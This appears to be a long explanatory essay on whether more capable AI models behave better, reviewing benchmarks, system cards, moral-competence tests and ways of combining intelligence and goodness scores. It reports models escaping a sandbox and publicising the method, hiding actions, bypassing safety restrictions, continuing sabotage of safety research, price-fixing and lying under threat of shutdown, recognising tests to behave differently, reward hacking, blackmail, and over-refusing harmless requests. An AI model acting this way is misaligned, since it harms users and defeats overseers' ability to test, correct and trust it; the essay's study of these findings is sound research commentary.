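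A safety test can also reward incompetence. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful jobs with several steps and measures how much of each one it completes. An agent that tries to commit fraud and gets stuck halfway therefore looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on graduate-level science questions, had the best safety score among 18 models. It may have refused the jobs or failed at them.

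A correlation between capability and "safety" can be positive because the test rewards knowledge, or negative because it rewards failure. Either way, we learn little about how the model would use its abilities.

### A choice that takes no skill

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove skill from the comparison. It gave an agent a task and two tools, either of which could complete it. One tool was safe, and the other was harmful and came with an explicit warning about the consequences. The safe tool kept returning errors while messages put the agent under pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of money. Any model able to use one tool could use the other, so its choice was weak evidence of its ability.

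Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for choosing harmful tools under pressure, 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 was among the most resistant. When the researchers gave a harmful tool an innocent-sounding name but kept its description and warning the same, the score of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. Apparently, o4-mini had been reacting more to the alarming name than to the harm.

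Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from the tendency to choose harmful tools. They also found that models often stated the safety rules correctly and then broke them. All the dangers were simulated, so the results don't measure how often the same models would cause real harm. Still, the test comes closer than R-Judge or AgentHarm to separating what a model can do from what it chooses to do.

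### Giving way to the user

Harmful tools are an extreme case. More often, a user wants a particular answer. A good adviser should change her mind when given a good reason, but not because somebody important disagrees with her.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions, each with two answers. They then told the models that experts, or most people, favoured one of the answers, without giving a reason. Sometimes this nudged the model towards the right answer and sometimes away from it.

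On factual questions, more accurate models were less likely to abandon a right answer under misleading pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and how often they did so. GPT-4o abandoned only 6 per cent of its right answers under misleading pressure, but corrected 21 per cent of its wrong ones when the pressure was helpful.

On moral questions, the correlation was +0.03, so knowing more facts did not protect models from pressure to change their answers. Under that pressure, the nine models on average abandoned 37 per cent of their right answers and corrected 37 per cent of their wrong ones.

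A serious problem weakens this evidence that capability doesn't bring moral firmness. Before anyone applied pressure, the models got only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions right, about the same as tossing a coin, and GPT-4o got 48.6 per cent. If a model's right answers are mostly lucky guesses, it has no moral knowledge to defend. Kim and Flanigan found that models also gave up more moral than factual answers when they had been very confident, but a model can be confident without knowing the answer. The experiment would be more convincing with moral questions that the models usually answer correctly.

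In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) found that more capable models could be easier to sway. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. By the end of the period, mergers had raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and had no effect in the other three. Fourteen models analysed the data, sometimes after a neutral request and sometimes for a user who wanted to show that prices had risen, or that they hadn't.

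The models that gave the most accurate estimates after a neutral request often moved furthest from the truth when the user hoped to find no increase. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects in that case. The pattern was similar when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

Allen and Peterson suggest that an able analyst knows more ways to analyse the same data and is better at guessing which result would please. That is plausible, but their measure also favours weak models in one respect. It records how much of the original estimate disappears under pressure, and a model that found no effect to begin with has no estimate to reduce. Some models may also have understood the request as asking for the best case for one side. A barrister who argues this way isn't being dishonest, as long as everyone knows she is doing it.

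The finding that people who reason better are more biased towards their own side mostly failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiment, so a single study of fourteen AI models should also be treated with caution.

### Which models are in the sample?

Wang and colleagues show how easily a correlation from a small set of models can mislead. In their first seven models, the ones that were better at recognising harmless records tended to be worse at avoiding harmful jobs, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they picked random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

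The same thing may have happened with a more worrying result. The researchers put models in fictional office scenarios where the models could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85 per cent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 per cent. Among the first 21 models, those with greater knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good conduct. When the researchers added another 19 models, the correlation across all 40 was only −0.16, and among the new models alone it was 0.07. These figures are too uncertain to show that the link really weakened, but there is now little reason to rely on the first one.

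Greater knowledge correlated slightly better with resisting "jailbreaks", tricks people use to get a model to answer forbidden requests. The correlation was 0.08 in the original set and 0.34 among 41 models. So even within one study, whether more capable models behaved better depended on the kind of bad behaviour.

Behavior also varied by developer. Among models with similar knowledge, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Knowing who made a model is therefore useful when choosing one, even if its capability score is already known.

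A newer study, *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models give safe advice to people who have few choices. Its 400 messages are based on human rights reports and don't state the main obstacle outright. In one, a PhD student in the United States can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban might tell her to apply for an emergency visa she can't get. Worse, a model might tell a stateless person to go to the police, who could detain him.

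All 15 models were better at understanding the person's situation than at suggesting something the person could do. GPT-6.1-Sol gave the best advice overall, but no model averaged more than 3.1 out of 5 for safety. Claude Opus 4.8's advice was much more practical than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but no safer.

Iranmanesh and colleagues emphasise that safety doesn't consistently follow capability. But across all 15 models, their published scores give a rank correlation of 0.87 between the overall quality of the advice and its safety, because the weakest models gave both the worst and the most dangerous advice. Among the eight best models, the correlation is only 0.14. It seems that a certain amount of understanding prevents many harmful mistakes, and that more understanding beyond that adds little.

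Some of this harm comes from incompetence, though. An adviser who sends a stateless man to the police because she doesn't know he could be detained may already be very kind, but she needs better information.

### What training hides

Even a large, reliable correlation between capability and good behavior wouldn't show the effect of capability alone. As developers make models more capable, they also train them to refuse some requests, admit mistakes and follow instructions. The amount and quality of this training vary between companies and from year to year.

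Suppose that a model's conduct depends on its capability, $C$, and on how much training in good conduct it has had, $T$:

$$\text{conduct} = a + bC + cT.$$

If each extra point of capability comes with $\delta$ extra points of conduct training, someone who compares models only by capability will see conduct change by $b + c\delta$ per point of capability. As a made-up example, let $b$ be −0.5, so that capability alone makes conduct slightly worse, and let $c$ be 2.

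| Conduct training added per point of capability | Change in conduct that an outsider sees |
|---|---|
| None | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 |

Capability has the same bad effect in every row, but an outsider could conclude that it makes models worse, better or no different. Something like this might explain why honesty fell with training compute in the first MASK results but rose with capability in later ones. Developers may have started to put more effort into training their best models to be honest. Nobody can confirm this from the data, because there is no comparable measure of $T$ for all the models.

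Greater capability might also improve conduct by helping models learn more from the same training. If honesty is partly a skill, a more capable model could learn it more quickly. But developers would have to choose to teach honesty, because the model could pick up bad habits just as easily.

To separate the effects, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Ren and colleagues took a step toward this by trying to make existing models more honest without building more capable ones. One of their methods, representation engineering, which works on a model's internal activity, improved honesty, though the models still lied.

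Training can also make conduct worse. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two ways this might happen when training rewards bad behaviour. In the simpler one, a model that learns to cheat on programming tests during training keeps cheating when users ask it for code. In the other, called emergent misalignment, a model rewarded for one fairly harmless kind of misconduct starts behaving badly in other ways, some of them possibly more dangerous.

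Anthropic's researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models to study this. They report that small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce models with subtle or consistently bad aims, but the Claude Sonnet 4 models they used are much less capable than the company's later ones.

The spread of bad behaviour supports the view that conduct depends on what developers reward. To separate changes in conduct from changes in capability, researchers would also need to test the model's abilities before and after the bad training. If the training also damaged its reasoning, confusion might partly explain its worse conduct.

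### The best-behaved model and the riskiest

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic called a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. By "aligned", Anthropic means roughly that the model behaves in line with its constitution, a document describing the values the company wants its Claude models to have.

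Anthropic explains the claims by comparing a careful, experienced mountain guide with a careless beginner. The experienced guide makes fewer mistakes but can put clients in greater danger, presumably because people hire her for harder climbs. Misconduct can be rarer and still do more total harm if each failure is worse, as with brilliant people who have bad aims.

Anthropic says it lets Mythos Preview work more independently than any earlier model, and that the model's skill at programming and cybersecurity makes it better at getting around restrictions. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally hid what they had done. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secure computer environment and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

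The company still put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had a commercial interest in a reassuring conclusion, but it also published evidence against itself, including errors in its training, monitoring and security. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, agrees that the model looks highly aligned for practical purposes, by the standards of language models. But he relies largely on Anthropic's own tests, which measure how often a model misbehaves under certain conditions and can't predict how it will behave in every job people give it.

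A model also doesn't have to be the most capable to behave better. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 has a similar alignment profile to Mythos Preview, although it is less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any previous model to leave flaws in code unreported.

### A more capable successor

Conduct did not continue to improve with capability in Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as the most capable model it had ever trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates its conduct as slightly behind that of Mythos Preview, about level with that of Opus 4.8 and ahead of that of all its other earlier models. Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5 is better aligned than other companies' models.

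The results varied from test to test. In about 1,000 artificial conversations designed around Claude's constitution, Mythos 5 scored highest or tied for highest on all 15 measures, including ethics and honesty. Another Claude model graded the answers and may have favoured those that resembled its own.

Mythos 5 did less well in some tests of its actions. Anthropic took real programming sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and restarted each one just before the destructive act. Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Opus 4.8 and more likely to bypass safety restrictions. Such behaviour was still rare, and Anthropic flagged only 1 to 2 per cent of sessions even in a test designed to provoke it.

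Andon Labs, an outside company, tested a version of the same model, Claude Fable 5, by having it run a simulated vending-machine business and warning it that only the most profitable agents would be allowed to keep operating. Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then went ahead. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor, but it refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

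This resembles the finance director's gap between knowing and doing, except that the model had noted that the customers were simulated. Someone who bankrupts her friends at Monopoly isn't necessarily greedy. But a model that behaves worse whenever it thinks a situation isn't real could do serious harm if it mistook a real business for a simulation.

The answer also depends on what counts as honesty. On four tests of factual knowledge, Mythos 5 did well mainly by getting more answers right. On three of the four, Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers because it more often declined to answer when uncertain. Someone who wanted as many correct answers as possible would choose Mythos 5, but Opus 4.8 might be safer for a user who couldn't check the answers.

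The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Mythos 5 never did so when it started a job from the beginning. The institute also placed models partway through jobs, giving them a record in which they had already begun the sabotage. Mythos 5 actively continued it in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1 per cent for Opus 4.8. The institute doesn't know how often a model would get into that position in real use.

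Greater capability may also make good results harder to trust. When the institute showed models pairs of real and imitation records and asked which was which, Mythos 5 was right 84 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 72 per cent. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but the institute warns that models may recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that can recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

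## Can goodness be measured apart from intelligence?

Anyone choosing between two AI systems can look up how each did on capability tests. It is much harder to find out which one behaves better, so people may guess. Experiments in Britain suggest that they base their guesses on intelligence.

### What people assume about clever machines

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine preregistered experiments with 3,895 people. Four concerned only AI. In the other five, participants read about either an imaginary AI system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

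In one of these, some people read that experts had used many tests and rated the agent's intelligence extremely high, and others read that they had rated it very low. The researchers asked everyone to assume the experts were right. The description of the agent's intelligence included nothing about its morals, but people still expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was a man or a machine.

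In another experiment, Tom starts with very low intelligence and takes a pill that makes him superhumanly clever. OmegaAI makes a similar leap through a breakthrough in machine learning. On a scale from one to seven, people raised their ratings of Tom's morality by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

Some of this is reasonable, because a more intelligent agent might well understand moral rules better. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. People rated the agent's competence by how well it knew moral norms, foresaw good and bad outcomes, and could explain why an act was right or wrong. They rated its motivation by how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The researchers also told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had. The table, calculated from the published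 estimates, shows how ratings changed when the agent became far more intelligent.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (could be chance) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

So people expected a machine that had only got better at achieving its goals to also care more about others. The leap made Tom seem more dangerous and OmegaAI slightly less so, perhaps because a cruel man is easier to imagine than a cruel machine. People still rated OmegaAI as the more dangerous of the two. But the differences between Tom and OmegaAI are less certain than the general link between intelligence and morality. Myers and Everett asked another 365 people directly how the leap would change the agent, and these people expected its moral motivation to rise about equally in both cases.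 In some experiments people rated a cleverer AI as more dangerous, and in others they rated it as less dangerous or the same.

The agents were imaginary, and people might judge a system differently after using it for a month. Nearly all the participants were British. The fairness question also asked about being unbiased, which takes skill as well as good will, so part of the rise in "motivation" may be competence. Myers and Everett also cite an earlier study in which people saw someone whose brain enhancement gave them superhuman abilities as less moral, so the effect may depend on how the agent became intelligent.

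The guess may be roughly right for today's AI systems. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models now tend to match human moral judgements better, but they credit this mainly to safety training. If the public credits intelligence instead, it may see less need for developers to pay for that training, and the guess could become wrong. A separate measure of goodness would help people notice if that happened.

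### Asking people about themselves

The main difference between measuring intelligence and measuring goodness is that goodness is easier to fake, and this affects every test of character. Someone who can't solve the problems on an intelligence test can't easily pretend to have solved them, but anyone can tick a box saying that they never cheat.

One widely used questionnaire is based on the HEXACO model of personality, which has six broad traits. One of them, honesty-humility, combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. The questionnaire asks, for instance, whether people would steal a fortune if they knew they could never get caught. This question is useful because it removes the risk that might otherwise keep a selfish person from stealing. But if an employer is going to read the answers, a selfish person has a reason to lie.

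Other psychologists look for what unpleasant traits have in common. They describe a "dark core", roughly a tendency to put one's own interests first at other people's expense, together with beliefs that excuse doing so. Asking about these beliefs is useful because a man who would never admit to cheating his customers may readily agree that customers who don't read the contract deserve what they get. But he can hide that opinion too once he realises why someone is asking.

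There are also questionnaires about good traits. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes the Light Triad, a 2019 scale that covers humanism (valuing each person), Kantianism (not treating people merely as tools) and faith in humanity. It also describes a study that compared 404 people with 2,092 language model responses to examine how dark and light traits shape moral judgement. A model can answer in whatever character someone asks it to play, so even a perfect score on such a scale would be weak evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time.

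### Asking people who know them

A manipulator can control his own answers more easily than what his ex-wife, his deputy and his neighbours say about him. If people who know someone from different parts of his life agree about his character, they have probably noticed something real.

It helps to ask several of them. If any two acquaintances' ratings of people's honesty have a correlation of $r$, the average of $k$ acquaintances' ratings should correlate with the average from another $k$ at

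$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.3. Two acquaintances would often disagree, but the averages of two groups of five would correlate at about 0.68.

However, averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If all five acquaintances know that a man is brilliant, Myers and Everett's results suggest that they may all overrate his kindness. Stellar and Willer found that people also thought wrongdoers less competent. Acquaintances' ratings therefore can't show how closely character and ability are related unless different people rate each trait, preferably without knowing about the other.

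A skilled cheat may also have fooled everybody, or may pick his own referees. His boss may have seen only his charming side, so it would be better to ask people who have worked under him and have nothing to lose by answering frankly.

### Can a language model know why something is wrong?

Researchers can put thousands of questions to an AI system and change one detail at a time. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors set out how to use such tests. They distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

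Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the roadmap, says in a university news article (UAB Reporter, 2026) that researchers don't yet have tests that could establish "moral expertise" in a model. He doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. Models have in effect memorised the usual moral test questions and the experts' comments on them. The roadmap therefore recommends questions that no model has seen, including some that encourage a model to give the answer people seem to want. One example involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

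Researchers should also change the details of each question. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when researchers add the party but not when they change the day. Models have sometimes failed much easier checks, in one case giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or required a short written reply.

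### Finding what matters in a cluttered story

People who need moral judgement rarely get a summary of the problem first. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can pick out the morally important facts for themselves. They gave six models 12 moral cases from earlier research. They also collected answers from ordinary people and chose the best one for each case. Then 590 judges compared answers in pairs on criteria such as which one better identified what mattered morally.

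In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 new cases, removed the moral language and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. They turned the judges' choices into a skill score, $\beta$, for each model. The chance that the answer from $A$ beats the one from $B$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}.$$

The table uses this formula to show how often each model would beat the human answers at identifying what mattered.

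| Model | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did clearly worse than people on the published cases, but three did on the cluttered ones. The gaps are modest, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still win about four times in ten. We can't be sure the clutter caused the drop, because the cluttered cases were also new, so models could no longer benefit from having seen the cases in training.

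Professional philosophers did no better than the other people in the second experiment. Perhaps philosophers aren't unusually good at this, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise a better answer. If the judges couldn't, their rankings of the models are less reliable too.

Much of the same team later tried to do without judges in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight newer models 1,000 cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features, then asked again after adding an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A program turned each list into numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the two lists were, with 1 meaning the same.

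The average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.69 for unrelated cases, depending on the model, and between 0.80 and 0.86 for the same case with and without clutter. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were mostly about. A much weaker model did far worse, so the test can detect at least some failures.

This is encouraging, but the test measures only whether the lists stay the same, not whether they are right. A model that listed "harm, fairness and honesty" for every case would get a perfect score without identifying anything in the cases themselves. The models were newer than those in the 2025 test, but the method also differed, so we can't tell how much the models had improved.

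In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes both tests, which come from his own laboratory, and writes that models now beat people, including philosophers, at identifying what matters morally in written cases. These tests do not support so strong a claim. The 2026 test had no human participants, and in the 2025 test no model clearly beat the human answers at identifying what matters morally in the cluttered cases.

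His case is stronger for the task of analysing a dilemma that someone has already written up. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tests how models reason about moral problems, not just what they conclude. According to Lazar, philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for each case, and the best models scored about 60 to 70 per cent, but nobody had measured how people would do on the same task. For *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Lazar and Menghang Zhu asked models to write the marking criteria instead, and these matched the experts' criteria by as much as 89 per cent. Scores on the original task also rose when the researchers removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria, so some of the models' apparent moral failings were faults in the marking.

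### Testing for wisdom

A model's answer could list every relevant fact and still recommend a bad decision. Psychologists who study wisdom in people often look for awareness of how little one knows, attention to other points of view and willingness to compromise. An equivalent test for a machine might leave an important fact out of a problem and check whether the machine's response includes a request for that fact.

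On the new cases in Kilov and colleagues' 2025 test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying what further information was needed, but worse at picking out which of the given facts mattered. A single score for "moral ability" could therefore hide important differences.

Wisdom also includes knowing when a rule shouldn't be followed. Lazar's laboratory asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would hurt nobody, and mixed in requests that a model should refuse. The GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with most of both. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds apart. If the researchers had counted only refusals of bad requests, the GPT models would have looked wise, even though they refused most requests of either kind.

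Another test measures whether a model's preferences are consistent. If a model has to choose between a fixed prize and a donation to a hospital, it should choose the donation at least as often when the donation grows. Lazar's team built 100 series of this kind, each with seven steps. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a model without fine-tuning.

Lazar thinks this kind of coherence is the key to trusting an agent in situations its training didn't cover, because without it we can't predict what the agent will do. That seems right, but a miser can be perfectly coherent. Coherence makes an agent's values easier to rely on, whether they are good or bad.

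### Who decides what is good?

People disagree about abortion, eating meat and how much they owe strangers. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that researchers also define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same kind of system. A critic could say that any score for goodness only measures agreement with whoever wrote the test.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that tests should look beyond whether a model's verdict matches a human one. Lazar says an answer should be reasonable, meaning well argued and within the range that society accepts. Two models could then disagree about eating meat and both pass, but a model that approved of forging a firm's accounts to protect a bonus would fail.

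This reply works well for the many cases that hardly anyone disputes, but what society accepts can be badly wrong. A test written this way in Britain in 1700 might have passed a defender of the slave trade. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* suggests avoiding part of this problem by checking the structure of an agent's moral thinking before deciding which values it should have. But a slave trader's views may be well organised. At some point the test's writers have to take a side, for instance by deciding that everyone's suffering counts, and they should be open about doing so.

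Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for different cultures. Such tests would help with customs, such as how to address an elder, but would be a poor way to decide whether torture is acceptable.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Even if everyone agreed on the answers, a bad agent could learn them. A finance director who lectures on fraud and forges her own accounts would do very well on most of the tests described here. Lazar also distinguishes recognising reasons from acting on them, and admits that his laboratory has worked mostly on recognising them. He remarks that people who want to become better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the best way.

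It is also unclear whether the word "motive" applies to machines. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe "linguistic pareidolia", the tendency to see a mind behind fluent text as people see faces in clouds. They say this impression can be much stronger than the evidence for it, but not that it is always mistaken. A model that writes movingly about a victim's suffering may not care about the victim.

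The best reply is to test goodness when acting well means giving something up. If a clerk returns an overpayment that nobody would have missed, we learn more about her honesty than we would from an essay she wrote on the subject. Researchers can test an AI agent similarly by giving it a task that it can finish only by breaking a promise. PropensityBench used pressure in a similar way. If the agent keeps its promise when the reward, the wording and the potential victim all change, concern for promises, or something that works like it, explains its behavior better than luck or imitation.

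This still doesn't prove that the motive is good. But we want to know about motives partly because they help us predict what someone will do when circumstances change, and testing an agent in many circumstances gives us some of that information directly. That may be enough to decide whether to let a system handle the payroll, but not to decide whether it deserves praise.

### When the agent knows it is a test

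Claude Mythos 5 was already good at telling real records from imitation ones, and people can often tell when they are being tested too. For example, a driver who usually speeds will keep to the limit with an examiner in the car.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents would misbehave if given the chance, and a test catches those 20 unless they realise they are being tested. The other 980 always pass.

| Share of bad agents that recognise the test | Bad agents that pass | Bad agents among all that pass |
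|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 18 | 1.8% |

Before the test, 2 per cent of the agents were bad. If nine in ten of the bad ones recognise the test, passing it is hardly any evidence of goodness.

Testers can respond by copying shops that send in inspectors disguised as customers. They can build tests from real work and check ordinary work at random, so that an agent never knows when it is being watched. A cautious bad agent would then have to behave well nearly all the time. Its motive would still be prudence rather than goodness, but the checks would protect customers for as long as they continued.

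The method is weakest for the behavior that is most important to test. A company can't safely find out whether a model would help build a biological weapon by giving it a real chance to do so. It has to use a simulation, and a capable model may notice that the situation isn't real.

### When people aim for the score

A measure of goodness may work well until someone is rewarded for raising it. If banks hired people for their honesty-humility scores, applicants would soon learn which answers score well. AI developers could train models to list the same moral features every time, and the models would do better on the 2026 test without becoming any more perceptive.

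Some of Lazar's own plans carry this risk. His laboratory has labelled 190 video clips with the moral and social considerations that matter in each, and it is training models on good examples of reasoning about them. If the clips capture something important, he argues, the training should raise the models' scores. But training on the answers to a worthless test would also raise scores on that test. To show that the models had really improved, researchers would have to test them on something quite different, such as how they treat a confused customer.

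Testers can also keep writing new cases, as the 2026 method allows, and keep some of them secret. But a model can learn the pattern behind a thousand similar cases, so combining very different kinds of evidence would be safer. A developer can more easily train a model to pass a written ethics test than ensure that it has a clean record with thousands of strangers.

Tests of intelligence have this problem too. Students cram for exams, and companies tune models for popular benchmarks, but nobody concludes that intelligence can't be measured at all. Students who cram for an exam do have to learn something, though, while someone who crams for a test of honesty may learn only what honest people say. Employers should therefore give more weight to evidence that a candidate couldn't rehearse, such as whether money went missing at their last job.

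## How should intelligence and goodness be weighed together?

Goodness is hard to measure. Even with reliable scores for both goodness and intelligence, an employer might have to choose between a brilliant applicant with few scruples and a decent one of average ability. If she uses a rule to combine the two scores into one, the rule determines which applicant ranks higher, so she needs to know how much it allows ability to make up for bad character.

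### Averages and minimums

Imagine that agent A scores 0.9 for intelligence and 0.1 for goodness, on scales from 0 to 1, and that agent B scores 0.5 for both. If $i$ is intelligence and $g$ is goodness, three simple rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | Moral view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, $(i+g)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | Enough intelligence makes up for a lack of goodness |
| Geometric mean, $\sqrt{i \times g}$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | Each quality matters more the less of it an agent has |
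| Minimum of $i$ and $g$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | Strength in one quality can't make up for weakness in the other |

Caperna (2023) writes in *Aggregation methods* that the arithmetic mean assumes perfect substitutability, because a surplus in one component fully offsets an equal shortfall in another.

The choice of rule also affects what a teacher or developer would try to improve. If A gains 0.1 in either quality, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.05. Its geometric mean rises from 0.3 to 0.32 if the gain is in intelligence, but to 0.42 if it is in goodness. Under the minimum rule, a gain in intelligence doesn't raise A's score.

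All three rules belong to one family:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{i^p + g^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

The arithmetic mean has $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. At $p = -1$, A scores 0.18. People who favour different rules may therefore disagree only about how heavily to penalise an imbalance.

Another option is to set a minimum standard of goodness, reject everyone below it and rank the rest by intelligence. With a standard of 0.4, B passes and A fails. This suits people who think of honesty as a duty that talent can't excuse anyone from. Trustees hiring someone to manage a pension fund might well prefer it. But goodness above the standard doesn't affect the ranking, and a small error in measuring someone close to 0.4 could decide the result.

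### When goodness is negative

Under all of these rules, becoming more intelligent never lowers an agent's result. The rules therefore can't account for the main worry about brilliant villains, which is that ability makes them worse. We can account for it by multiplying intelligence by goodness and letting goodness fall below zero for agents that want to do harm.

At a goodness of −0.5, raising intelligence from 0.3 to 0.9 moves the product of the two scores from −0.15 to −0.45, three times as bad. Their arithmetic mean would rise from −0.1 to 0.2, so a malicious agent would appear to become good just by becoming more intelligent. The minimum would stay at −0.5, and the geometric mean would be undefined, because a negative product has no real square root.

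Multiplying the two treats goodness as the direction an agent is heading in and intelligence as how far it gets. That fits Kant's villain, and it makes sense for predicting how an agent will affect other people. It works less well as a judgement of moral worth. A kind person with no ability would score zero, the same as someone who cared about nobody, although Kant thought a good will kept its full worth even if it achieved nothing.

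Zero is also an odd score for an indifferent agent. A machine that cared only about paperclips might do enormous harm without wishing anyone ill. We could score indifference as negative, but the score would then reflect the likely results of the machine's aims as well as the aims themselves.

### A precedent from the United Nations

The United Nations Development Programme had a similar problem when it compared countries. Its Human Development Index, published since 1990, combines health, education and income. Until 2010 it used an arithmetic mean, so a country could make up for a fall in its health score with an equal rise in its income score.

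In 2010 the UNDP switched to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index. The UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) explains why with three sets of scores: (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). All three have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but their geometric means are about 0.36, 0.44 and 0.5. The UNDP wanted to reward balance because it defines human development as the freedom to live a long, healthy *and* creative life, and none of these qualities substitutes for the others.

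Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income would make up for losing a year of life expectancy under the new formula. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) put the figure at 51 cents per person a year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe could therefore have raised its score by giving up a year of life expectancy for an extra 52 cents per person a year. The UNDP had made the index less tolerant of imbalance, but Zimbabwe's income was so low that the index rewarded almost any sacrifice of health for money.

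Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that critics should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its results. He added that the index measures what people are able to do with their lives, not how much a year of life is worth in itself. That answers part of Ravallion's objection, but people often discover what is wrong with a principle by looking at its results, and few would accept Zimbabwe's 52 cents. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) agreed that the old formula was flawed but objected that the new one created new problems.

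The same thing could happen with intelligence and goodness. Take an agent with a goodness of 0.9 and an intelligence of 0.1, the reverse of A. Its geometric mean is 0.3, which would rise to 0.32 if it gave up 0.4 in goodness to gain 0.1 in intelligence. Someone who chose the geometric mean to stop intelligence from making up for bad character might find that it also encourages kind but slow agents to become much less kind for a small gain in intelligence.

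Multiplying scores also causes trouble at zero, because a country at the bottom of one scale would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. In 2011 the UNDP lowered the minimum on its income scale from $163 to $100 because the geometric mean is too sensitive to values near zero. An agent's overall score would depend just as heavily on where its examiners set zero on the goodness scale.

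### One score or two?

Someone also has to choose the weights. B scores higher than A, 0.5 to 0.42, if goodness counts for 60 per cent of an arithmetic mean, but A scores higher, 0.58 to 0.5, if it counts for 40 per cent. The UNDP gives its three components equal weight because it judges them equally important. IPSP's *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026) objects that, without a theory of what an index is for, such weights rest only on convention or convenience.

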